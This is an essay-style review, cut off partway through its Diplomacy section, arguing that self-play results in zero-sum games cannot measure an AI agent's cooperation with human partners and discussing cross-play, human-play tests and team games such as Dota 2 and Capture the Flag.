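# Why self-play in zero-sum games cannot measure cooperation with people, and what tests could replace it

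## Games, partners and scores: the background

Researchers have used games to test computers for almost as long as there have been computers. In the best-known tests, a program plays against a strong person or another program, and the result measures its skill. Several of the strongest programs learned mainly by playing against copies of themselves. A program that works with a person has to be good at the task and also fit its actions to what the person does. Researchers have had to look for other ways to measure that second ability.

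### Contests with champions

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explained that board games are useful for research because expert play is hard, yet the measure of performance is clear-cut and a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the end of the game. Other researchers also hoped to learn about intelligence itself. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces this hope to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Shannon argued that a successful program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

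Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the outcome towards the estimate it made one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. It began by playing randomly, so its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while games between people take 50 or 60. In late 1991, the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

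Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, relied on computing power and evaluated 200 million positions a second. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, returned to learning. It first studied thousands of games between human experts and then played against different versions of itself, according to the company's page *AlphaGo*. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that used no human games and was given only the rules. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match against it AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

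Poker added hidden cards. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, named private information and the game's size as the reasons computers had taken so long to beat top players. Their program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four professionals in January 2017 and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. A successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker.

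People have come to read less into such wins over the years. According to IBM's history page *Deep Blue*, many saw the 1997 match as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with human intelligence. When Google announced the result in Seoul, it said the win was a good sign for using the same methods on other problems, but that a machine with the full range of human abilities was still a long way off. In its account of Pluribus, Facebook uses "superhuman" to mean only that a program beats human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run.

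Ensmenger thinks chess served the field badly because the fast search that won tournaments drew researchers away from more widely useful ideas. That complaint predates AlphaZero, which *Learning to Play* (2026) credits with first showing that one design could be both general and strong. The later programs therefore answer the part of the complaint about technique, but they did not change the kind of game used as a test. Siu, Peña and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021) that nearly all the demonstrations of superior AI had come from purely adversarial games, and that the ability to work in a team had received little study.

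### Who gains, and who sees what

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, as is a bet between two friends on a football match. In a shared-reward game, also called a common-payoff or fully cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff. For example, two friends who have lost each other in a strange city must each guess where the other will go, and either both succeed or both fail. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller haggling over a used car both prefer a sale to no sale, but every pound off the price helps the buyer and hurts the seller.

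The difference matters for testing because a player benefits from an opponent's mistake in a zero-sum game, whereas a partner's mistake in a shared-reward game lowers everyone's reward.

Games also differ in what the players can see. Both chess players see the whole board. In a game of partial information each player sees only part of the state of the game, as in poker, or in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Most research on cooperation under partial information uses one mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Two people carrying a sofa down a winding staircase will do as an illustration. The model has these parts:

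- a set of states, here every possible position of the sofa and its carriers;
- a set of actions for each member of the team, such as lifting, tilting, stepping or stopping;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions together;
- an observation rule, which fixes what each member sees (the lower carrier may see the wall behind the sofa, the upper one the banister);
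- one reward, the same number for the whole team;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for somewhat less.

Each member follows a policy, a rule that turns that member's own history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. This is the decentralised part: when the moment comes to act, nobody can consult the other's eyes. Speech, where the game allows it, counts as one more action. The policies of all members together form the joint policy π, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

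J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the actions that the members take at that step, and R the shared reward.

Under these conditions, a partner's action both changes the state and gives evidence about things that only the partner can see. If the upper carrier stops, for example, there may be a child on the landing. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that the value of a signal depends on the whole scheme it belongs to, because the receiver has to know in which other situations the sender would have given the same signal. A convention is an agreed meaning or habit that works only if the partner shares it. Two knocks on the sofa frame can mean either "stop" or "go on", as long as both carriers understand them the same way.

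### Two meanings of self-play

Siu and colleagues call self-play an "overloaded term". It can refer to a way of training an agent or a way of grading one, and the two are easy to confuse. In self-play training, an agent learns by playing with or against copies of itself, as TD-Gammon and AlphaZero did. A self-play score is the result an agent gets when copies of it fill every seat. Either can be used without the other. SmartBot, a Hanabi program with hand-written rules, never trained, yet Bard and colleagues report a self-play score of 22.99 out of 25 for it. Tesauro trained TD-Gammon by self-play but graded it against people.

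In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent's total score against a copy of itself doesn't measure its skill. One copy wins exactly what the other loses, so the total is always zero, and evaluators need an outside opponent to grade the agent. In a shared-reward game, the agent and its copy can earn a high score together, so evaluators can get what looks like a measure of teamwork without bringing in an outside partner.

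Two other scores measure how well an agent plays with unfamiliar partners. A cross-play score is the result it gets with AI partners it did not train with, and a human-play score is the result it gets with real people. It is clearer to keep the two separate, because people can do things during a game that most trained agents cannot, though Siu and colleagues treat human play as a special case of cross-play.

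A hypothetical agent shows how much the three can differ. In each of a game's 20 rounds, a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. One player sees where it is and can only flash a red or a blue lamp. The other sees only the lamp and opens a door, and both earn a point if the prize is behind it. The agent trained with a copy of itself and always uses the code they settled on, red for left and blue for right.

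The agent scores 20 with its copy. For cross-play, its designer repeats the training ten times from different random starting points and pairs the agent with each of the ten new agents. Five of them settle on the same code as the agent and score 20 with it, while the other five settle on the reverse code and score 0. The average is 10, which is what two players would get by guessing. Suppose that people who play with the agent guess for four rounds, notice the pattern and then follow it without error. They collect about 2 points while guessing and 16 afterwards, for a human-play score of 18.

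The score also depends on the people, even when the agent stays the same. If each person played only one round with the agent, nobody would have time to learn the code and the success rate would fall back to one half. If the people all came from a club where red has always meant right, their success rate would start out below one half.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the first two scores. The self-play score of a joint policy is its value J. The cross-play score of two separately trained teams is the average of two results, one from pairing the first team's first player with the second team's second player, and one from the reverse pairing. Scores from many training runs form a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. The gap is the average of the diagonal minus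 the average of the rest, and a large gap means that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions. For the lamp agents, the gap would be 20 minus roughly 10. An average can hide much of the variation in scores. Wolski and colleagues observed that real cross-play scores also tend to fall into separate clusters.

### Two kinds of stranger

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate with a separately trained partner the first time they meet. In the strict sense of the term, both have trained by the same method. In the paper's example, several firms have self-driving cars that will meet in traffic. The firms may agree beforehand on how their cars should learn, but not on what the cars should do.

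Such an agreement can raise scores a lot. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. The nine are indistinguishable, so players who aim for one of them will match one time in nine and can expect about 0.11 points. Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, steers agents away from choices that depend on arbitrary labels. If both players' designers use it, both players choose the tenth lever and score 0.9 points every time.

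Researchers seldom have agents built by a second designer, so they rerun their own program with a different random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and count the resulting agents as strangers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut inflates the method's scores. They trained 176 policies with 22 differently coded versions of Other-Play, in a test game called Yokai, and discarded the 11 versions that scored poorly even in self-play. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points with each other and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is no meaningful difference. This suggests that coding details matter little for this method in this game. It does not address the wider objection in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) that partners from the same method are too narrow a sample. That paper adds 40 partners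 from four kinds of self-play training that were not designed for playing with strangers.

Ad hoc teamwork, the older and looser problem, means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates of any origin without prior agreement, as when a robot joins a football team already on the pitch. The newcomer may learn about its teammates as it plays. Bard and colleagues proposed a test in which the agent first sees ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves, then replaces one of them for a single game.

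A human partner belongs in this second category, since people have not agreed to use any particular training method. Hu and colleagues called cross-play "a cheap proxy" for play with people, reasoning that agents that fail with other runs of their own method are unlikely to do better with humans. They came to regard high cross-play scores as necessary for good zero-shot performance with people. The argument is plausible when people have no time to adapt, but it weakens over a longer game, as the lamp agent's 18 points suggest. In either case, a high cross-play score does not guarantee a high human-play score.

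### Models of people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also build models of human players. Behaviour cloning trains a model on recorded human play to copy the action a person took in each situation. These models tend to do badly in situations the recordings do not cover. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had to work around this weakness.

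A best response is the strategy that scores highest given the other players' strategies. To approximate one, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, treated a model that imitates human players as part of the game environment and trained an agent to score as highly as possible with it. Such an agent learns to play well with the model, and it will play well with people only to the extent that the model resembles them.

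A model trained on human play can also stand in for a person during a test, and is then called a human proxy. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores for self-play, cross-play, cross-play with held-out partners, play with a cloned human proxy, and real-time play with human participants.

Most studies leave out the last of these. When Siu and colleagues surveyed work on Hanabi in 2021, they found only a handful of experiments with human players, which they attributed to the time and effort such trials take. We therefore need to know what evidence is required to show that a system cooperates well with people, and how much of it a test without people can supply.

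## Why any equilibrium will do against an opponent but not with a partner

A player in a two-player zero-sum game can prepare for every possible opponent at once without knowing anything about them, but no such preparation exists for partners. A short mathematical argument explains the difference, and also helps explain how TD-Gammon, which trained only against itself, came within a point of a former world champion.

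### The guarantee against an opponent

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Game theorists call a strategy mixed when it sets the probability of each move and leaves the choice to chance. Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

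For two-player zero-sum games, the mathematician John von Neumann had proved something stronger in 1928. Let u(x, y) be the average payoff to the first player when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. The second player receives −u(x, y) and so wants u to be small. Suppose the first player must announce x before the second player picks a reply. The most that the first player can then secure is the maximum over x of the minimum over y. If the second player must announce first, the maximum and the minimum change places. Having to announce looks like a handicap, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem it costs nothing when players can use mixed strategies:

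max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The number v is the value of the game.

In any equilibrium (x, y), y is a best reply to x, so u(x, y) is the least the first player can earn by playing x, which is at most v. Likewise, x is a best reply to y, so u(x, y) is the most anyone can earn against y, which is at least v. The payoff is therefore exactly v, so x guarantees the first player at least v against every opponent, and y holds every opponent to at most v.

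If (x′, y′) is another equilibrium, then (x, y′) is an equilibrium too. Playing x guarantees the first player at least v, and playing y′ limits the first player to at most v, so the first player's payoff is exactly v. Neither player can do better by switching, because the first player can't get more than v against y′, and the second can't hold the first below v when the first plays x.

Nash named this property interchangeability. He called a game solvable if its equilibria have it, and noted that two-player zero-sum games are always solvable. A year earlier, in the note *Equilibrium points in n person games*, he had pointed out that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, which isn't always true of other games.

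An agent that has found one equilibrium strategy can therefore use it against a stranger who has found a different one, or none. A person's mistakes can never push the agent's average payoff below v, and they often raise it above v. They don't always raise it, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks signs at random averages zero even against someone who plays rock every time.

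Hu and colleagues note that if self-play training converges, it converges to an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, that is enough for the guarantee to hold, even if the agent has never played a human.

The guarantee does not help designers grade players. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player and a player who always picks rock both average zero against copies of themselves, so designers still need outside opponents to tell the two apart.

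### Two good equilibria and a bad result

Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1 point, the best possible result. Otherwise they collide and each earns 0. Both ways of passing are equilibria, but a player who follows one earns nothing with a partner who follows the other.

The proof fails with a partner because a best reply has the opposite effect. An opponent's best reply to x minimizes x's payoff, so x earns at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. In a shared-reward game, a partner's best reply maximizes x's payoff, so when an agent and its copy are in equilibrium, their self-play score is the most the agent's strategy can earn with any partner. That score doesn't show how much less the strategy could earn with a different partner.

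Nash's paper contains a harsher version of the corridor, in which both players get 1 if they match and −10 if they don't. He calls this game "unsolvable". A cautious player can still guarantee an average of −4.5 by tossing a coin, because the players then match half the time whatever the partner does. No other strategy guarantees more, but the precaution only makes sense if the partner is trying to cause a collision.

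People often do better than this. In another of Nash's examples, the players again have two ways to match, but each prefers a different one. His theory gave no basis for choosing between the two, though he remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards one of them. Hu and colleagues describe a possible reason in their discussion of the friends who have lost each other in New York. Real options have names and associations that an abstract description of the game leaves out, and people with a shared background can use these to guess what the other will choose.

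In Hu and colleagues' lever game, two strangers score only if they choose the same lever. If all ten levers are worth 1 point, both choosing any given lever is an equilibrium worth 1, but the strangers have no way to settle on the same one and can expect only 0.1. Lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 lets them both pick out the odd lever and earn a sure 0.9, nine times what they could expect before. If they chose among the other nine levers instead, they could expect only about 0.11.

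Ordinary self-play fails here because it trains an agent to maximise its score with a copy of itself. Matching on any full-value lever scores 1 and matching on the odd lever scores 0.9, so training never selects the odd one. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed completely when paired with self-play agents trained separately. Agents trained by Other-Play scored 0.9 in both settings. An evaluator who saw only the self-play scores would have ranked the agents in the wrong order.

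Even partners who follow the same equilibrium can do badly. Bard and colleagues describe a team in which nobody tries to pass on information and nobody pays attention to what the others do. This is an equilibrium because no player can gain by signalling while the others ignore signals, or by watching for signals while the others send none. Agents that learn separately can get stuck there. They could not get stuck in a worse equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium yields the same v.

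### What a person's mistake does

In the corridor and lever examples, the players make no mistakes, but their choices fail to match. Carroll and colleagues studied mistakes. They asked why agents that had never encountered people in training did not fail badly against human experts, and suspected that the agents were protected because the games were competitive. They illustrate this with two tiny games. In each, the AI chooses left or right, then the person does the same, and the game ends with a number.

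In the contest, the AI wants a high number and the person wants a low one. The AI assumes that the person will reply perfectly, so it goes right, where a perfect reply leaves it with 3. The person makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7.

In the joint task, both players want a high number. The AI again assumes a perfect reply, and this time it goes left, where the best reply would give them both 8. The person makes a mistake and they both get 1, the lowest number in the game.

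Because of the same false belief about the person, the AI scored 4 points more than it expected in the contest and 7 points fewer in the joint task. To choose well in the joint task, the AI needs to estimate what the person will do. Suppose going right would have paid 5 whatever the person did, and the person follows up correctly on the left with probability p. Going left is then worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 4/7. An agent whose only partner has been a fully trained copy of itself will have seen the correct follow-up nearly every time, so it will go left. The AI needs no such estimate in the contest, because going right guarantees it at least 3 points against anyone.

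Two trees with hand-picked numbers can show that people's mistakes can do this much damage, but not how often they do, or how much of the damage a skilled agent could repair in a longer game. Carroll and colleagues treated the matter as a hypothesis and built a cooking game to test it.

### Being hard to read and being easy to read

In a game of partial information, a move also gives evidence about what the player can see. An opponent can exploit that evidence, so good players randomize their moves to reveal less.

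Nash analyzed a small poker game in which three players each hold one card, either high or low. The game has one equilibrium, in which the first player to act opens the betting with a high card only about 31% of the time. If the first two players pass, the third bets with a low card about 64% of the time. So players cannot be sure from a pass or a bet whether someone's card is high or low.

The gain is easier to calculate in a two-player game. Each player puts one chip in the pot. The first player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, looks at it, and either passes or bets another chip. If the first player passes, they show the card and win the pot if it is high or lose it if it is low. If they bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or match the extra chip and see the card.

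If the first player bets on every high card and never on a low one, the second player learns to fold whenever there is a bet. The first player then wins one chip on high cards and loses one on low cards, averaging zero. Suppose the first player also bets on a third of the low cards. Only three in four bets now come from a high card, and the second player loses an average of one chip per bet, whether they fold or match. The first player bets on two deals in three and loses one chip on the others, so they average a third of a chip per deal, all because the second player can't tell which bets are bluffs.

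In a cooperative version of the game, the cards and the two signals stay the same, but both players earn a point when the second player names the card correctly. Betting on high cards and passing on low ones earns a point every time. If the first player keeps bluffing as in the poker game, which was worth a third of a chip against an opponent, the second player gets one deal in six wrong and the average falls to 5/6 of a point. Hu and colleagues make the same point about the "inhuman" strategies that self-play tends to produce, which may be an advantage in a zero-sum game but are less useful to an agent that has to coordinate with its partner rather than trick them.

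To understand even an honest player, a partner has to know what the player's signals mean. Much can depend on this in Hanabi, where the players try to play 25 cards in the right order without seeing their own hands. A hint can name either the colour or the rank of cards in someone's hand, and Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of every card, so good players also work out why a partner chose one hint over another. For example, a player who is told that a certain card is red may conclude that it can be played at once, because the partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it.

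Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. Carl will assume it is the white 2, which the team needs next. Ben can see that it is the red 2, and that playing it would be an error because nobody has played the red 1. The only sensible explanation for Ann's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and that she expects him to play it first. The hint gets both cards played, but only if Ben assumes Ann had a reason for it, and Ann has to count on him to assume this.

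Agents trained together find codes that are just as efficient but far less transparent. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. These hints were true and informative, but no human partner would have understood them straight away.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The guarantee against opponents holds only for exact equilibrium strategies. Nobody can calculate one for a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so trained programs only approximate equilibrium. Researchers measure the shortfall by a program's exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a best response scores against it. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and the value of the game is 0, a program that loses 97 games out of 100 to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 0.94.

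Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could query KataGo's neural network but could not inspect its internals, and they used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

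Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team fixed that weakness, a new adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, though both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

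KataGo's developer then added such positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries that still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with KataGo's search set far above the level needed for superhuman play. After they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting.

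The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five strong programs besides KataGo that are vulnerable to the ring attack. All of them used the same type of neural network, so Tseng and colleagues built a program with a different type, and it lost as well. That left self-play training as a likely cause. In self-play, a program only meets an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning, so it may rarely explore positions that neither side would create.

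Wang and colleagues report that human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. In a livestream described in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said that the best programs lose to deliberately chaotic, weak-looking play. He said this in passing, without game records, but it agrees with the experiments.

Beating KataGo by playing good Go remains much harder. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin started the second game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

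These defeats weaken the claim that human errors can only help an agent in a contest. Against KataGo, moves that look like errors can win the game. So even in Go, results depend partly on who is playing, and a long record of wins over professionals did not show how the program would do against an unfamiliar kind of opponent.

However, KataGo lost to opponents that had searched for a weakness or to people who had studied one, while an agent in a shared-reward game can fail with the first well-meaning stranger who follows a different convention.

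### How strong is "cannot"?

Researchers have used this argument to support successively larger claims. Bard and colleagues used it in 2019 to explain why Hanabi would test abilities that chess and poker had not. The same year, Carroll and colleagues used it to predict that agents trained to play well with other AI agents would do much worse with people. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues made it part of a case for redirecting research. They wrote that two-player zero-sum games had been productive because their solutions are interchangeable, carry worst-case guarantees and are comparatively easy to compute, but that such games give agents no opportunity to learn how to cooperate.

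Dafoe and colleagues also argued that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 different games in which two players have two options each and only the ranking of the outcomes matters, and in the great majority the players share some interest. To see whether research reflected this, they sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", a method they call rough. Work on conflicting interests received around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent research in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers.

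Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in a 2021 comment in *Nature*. In their view, work on other kinds of AI is "unlikely" to produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect, according to a summary by the Cheriton School of Computer Science, where one of them works (*Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, 2021).

"Unlikely" is a forecast and a weaker claim than "cannot", but a strict "cannot" is easy to defend as a matter of logic. Suppose two machines run the same chess program, but one has learned a clear lamp code for showing a partner where a prize is, while the other flashes its lamp at random. They will get identical results against every chess opponent, so no contest score, however detailed, can show which one is useless as a partner.

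But this argument does not rule out using self-play results as an indirect measure of cooperation. The same reasoning would exclude using chess results to estimate skill at Go, or an exam to estimate any ability it doesn't test directly. Evaluators often rely on indirect measures, and these work well enough when the two abilities tend to occur together. Self-play results would therefore be useful if agents that win more contests also tend to be better partners.

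Skill in zero-sum games and skill in cooperation might be related. Planning ahead and keeping track of hidden cards help in both kinds of game, and an agent that cannot follow the rules will fail at either. Methods can also carry over. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm developed for poker, later improved results in mixed-motive games. But the lever game and the card game show that training for one goal can produce habits that hurt the other. These examples do not establish how strong the overall relationship is.

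To find out whether contest results predict results with human partners, researchers would have to rank the same agents on each and compare the rankings. The correlation would depend on which agents they chose. A set that ranged from random players to champions would probably show a strong correlation, because the worst agents would be bad at both. Among champions alone, the correlation could be close to zero, and those are the agents an evaluator most needs to tell apart.

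Games with both teammates and opponents test cooperation and competition in the same match, so a win may not show that an agent cooperates well. Teams of people and AI agents had already done well in two such games, Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues warned that the advantage might have come from the agents' individual skill and not from any coordination with the people.

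## Dota 2, Capture the Flag and Diplomacy: contests that include teammates or allies

Unlike chess and poker, many contests are played between teams. A player who can't cooperate should hurt the team's chances, so a team's victories might seem to measure cooperation as well as skill. Two AI systems from 2018 and 2019 made this look plausible. Both learned by playing against other AI agents, then played on teams with people without further training.

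### Dota 2 with AI teammates

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained its program, OpenAI Five, through ten months of self-play. The program played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil. It then played 7,257 competitive games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them, although in 3,140 of those wins the human team had abandoned the game.

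Five copies of one neural network controlled the team's five heroes. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they see, so the copies received almost identical information. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this sharing makes Dota 2 equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game. Each team is in effect one player controlling five heroes. The guarantee against any opponent therefore applies to the team as a whole, and doesn't cover a team in which a person controls one of the heroes.

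Even so, OpenAI (2019) reported that the program had "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans". This surprised the company, which had considered a cooperative match the year before but assumed it would need special training. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes a show match in which each team had two Dota 2 personalities and three bots. One of them, Sheever, recalled that a bot's hero had died trying to help hers, and said she seldom got that kind of trust from human teammates. Testers told OpenAI they felt supported, learned from the bots and had fun.

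The public also played 35,466 cooperative games over the same four days, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) quotes the final totals OpenAI posted, which include a win rate only for the competitive games. A win rate would have meant little in the format of the show match, where each side had two people and three bots, because half of the mixed teams win however well or badly they cooperate. The testers' comments are encouraging, but OpenAI gave no ratings of human teammates for comparison.

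### Capture the Flag with strangers

DeepMind ran a more controlled test, described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). It used a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams have five minutes to capture each other's flag as often as they can. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base. The agents saw only the picture on the screen, and the map layout changed from game to game.

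The researchers trained 30 agents together. For each game they picked four of similar skill and split them at random into two pairs, so every agent had to adapt to a variety of teammates. This training was broader than ordinary self-play, but all the teammates were still trained by the same method.

Forty people with experience of such games then took part in five tournaments of eight people each. Each person played seven games, with teammates and opponents drawn at random from the other people and two kinds of trained agent. The researchers didn't tell the participants which players were AI and didn't let them communicate. These rules kept people's opinions of AI from affecting how they judged a teammate, but also removed the main way human teams coordinate. In a separate study, the researchers let two professional game testers talk to each other. After six hours of practice on one fixed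 map, the testers had worked out the agents' preferred routes and could beat them consistently. On changing maps, they won only 25% of games.

In the tournaments, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. People beat a pair of agents only when their teammate was an agent, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never seen. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account, adds that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but it gives no figures.

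The Capture the Flag results support the warning by Carroll and colleagues that such teams may win through the AI's individual skill. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a newly visible opponent in about half the time. A teammate with those skills is useful even if it ignores its partner, and it may also seem collaborative to a partner who mainly notices how many flags the team captures. DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them. Fast reactions therefore don't fully explain the agents' success, but the rest could be due to good navigation as easily as good teamwork.

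The rating system in the study shows how far skill alone can go. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each player a rating and assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If D is one team's total minus the other's, the first team's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This formula has no term for how well two teammates suit each other. Suppose an agent's rating is about 512 points above a person's. Against a pair of agents, a mixed team then trails by 512 points and wins 5% of its games, while a pair of people trails by 1,024 points and wins about one game in 360. This is very close to the tournament results, in which mixed teams won occasionally and human pairs never won. Individual ratings alone can therefore explain the 5%, without any coordination between the person and the agent.

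Jaderberg and colleagues also removed the opponents and counted how many flags a pair fetched in a match. Pairs of their best agent averaged 37 flags, while pairs trained by simple self-play, with the game's standard points as reward, averaged 9. This is a shared-reward task, so fetching more flags suggests better teamwork. But each pair consisted of two copies of the same agent, so the result is a self-play score.

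### Separating skill from teamwork

To measure how much of a mixed team's success comes from coordination, researchers could compare the agent with a baseline that plays equally well but ignores its partner, having been trained with its teammate hidden from view. To match the two for skill, they could pair each with a teammate who stands still, then handicap the better one until both win equally often against the same opponents. A suitable handicap would be to discard some of its successful tags, as Jaderberg and colleagues did to lower their agents' accuracy.

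The researchers would then pair both programs with the same people against the same opponents, without telling anyone which program was which. Suppose the baseline's teams win half their games and the agent's teams win 64%. On the rating scale above, the agent's way of working with a partner adds about 100 points to its team's rating.

The partners should vary as well. An agent that has learned one set of habits may do better than the baseline with people who share them and worse with people who don't, and its average difference from the baseline could then be zero. A result below the baseline would mean that the agent's attempts to coordinate made the team do worse than if the agent had ignored its partner. The Capture the Flag tournaments varied the partners but had no partner-blind baseline.

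Later research on mixed teams used Honor of Kings, another game between two teams of five. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023) divides play into "micro-operations", such as dodging an attack, and "macro-strategy", such as crossing the map to help a teammate. This distinction could make the comparison easier to run, because two agents could share the same micro-operations and differ only in whether they consider their teammates when deciding where to go. Without such a control, a mixed team's win rate in Honor of Kings has the same two possible explanations as in Capture the Flag.

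A win rate also leaves out much of what people want from a teammate. The players surveyed for *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) had goals besides winning, including a high personal score, memorable moments and a good share of the game's resources. An agent can help with these goals by sharing what it collects or protecting its partner, but it can also win the match without helping its partner achieve any of them.

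### Zero-sum games with a third player

Dota 2 and Capture the Flag each have two sides. A game in which three or more players have separate scores can be zero-sum and still reward cooperation. Any game becomes zero-sum if you add a dummy player who makes no moves and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs.

The two people in the corridor earn 1 point each if they pass. If we add a dummy player who loses 2 points when they pass and gets 0 when they collide, the payoffs always add up to zero, but the two walkers still face the same problem.

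The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games comes from having exactly two players with opposite interests. Self-play can still work with more players, as Bakhtin and colleagues note it did in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial. Problems arise when players can gain by working together and have more than one way to do it.

### Diplomacy with and without allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same moment. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Players can hardly win without help from others, even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages and have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

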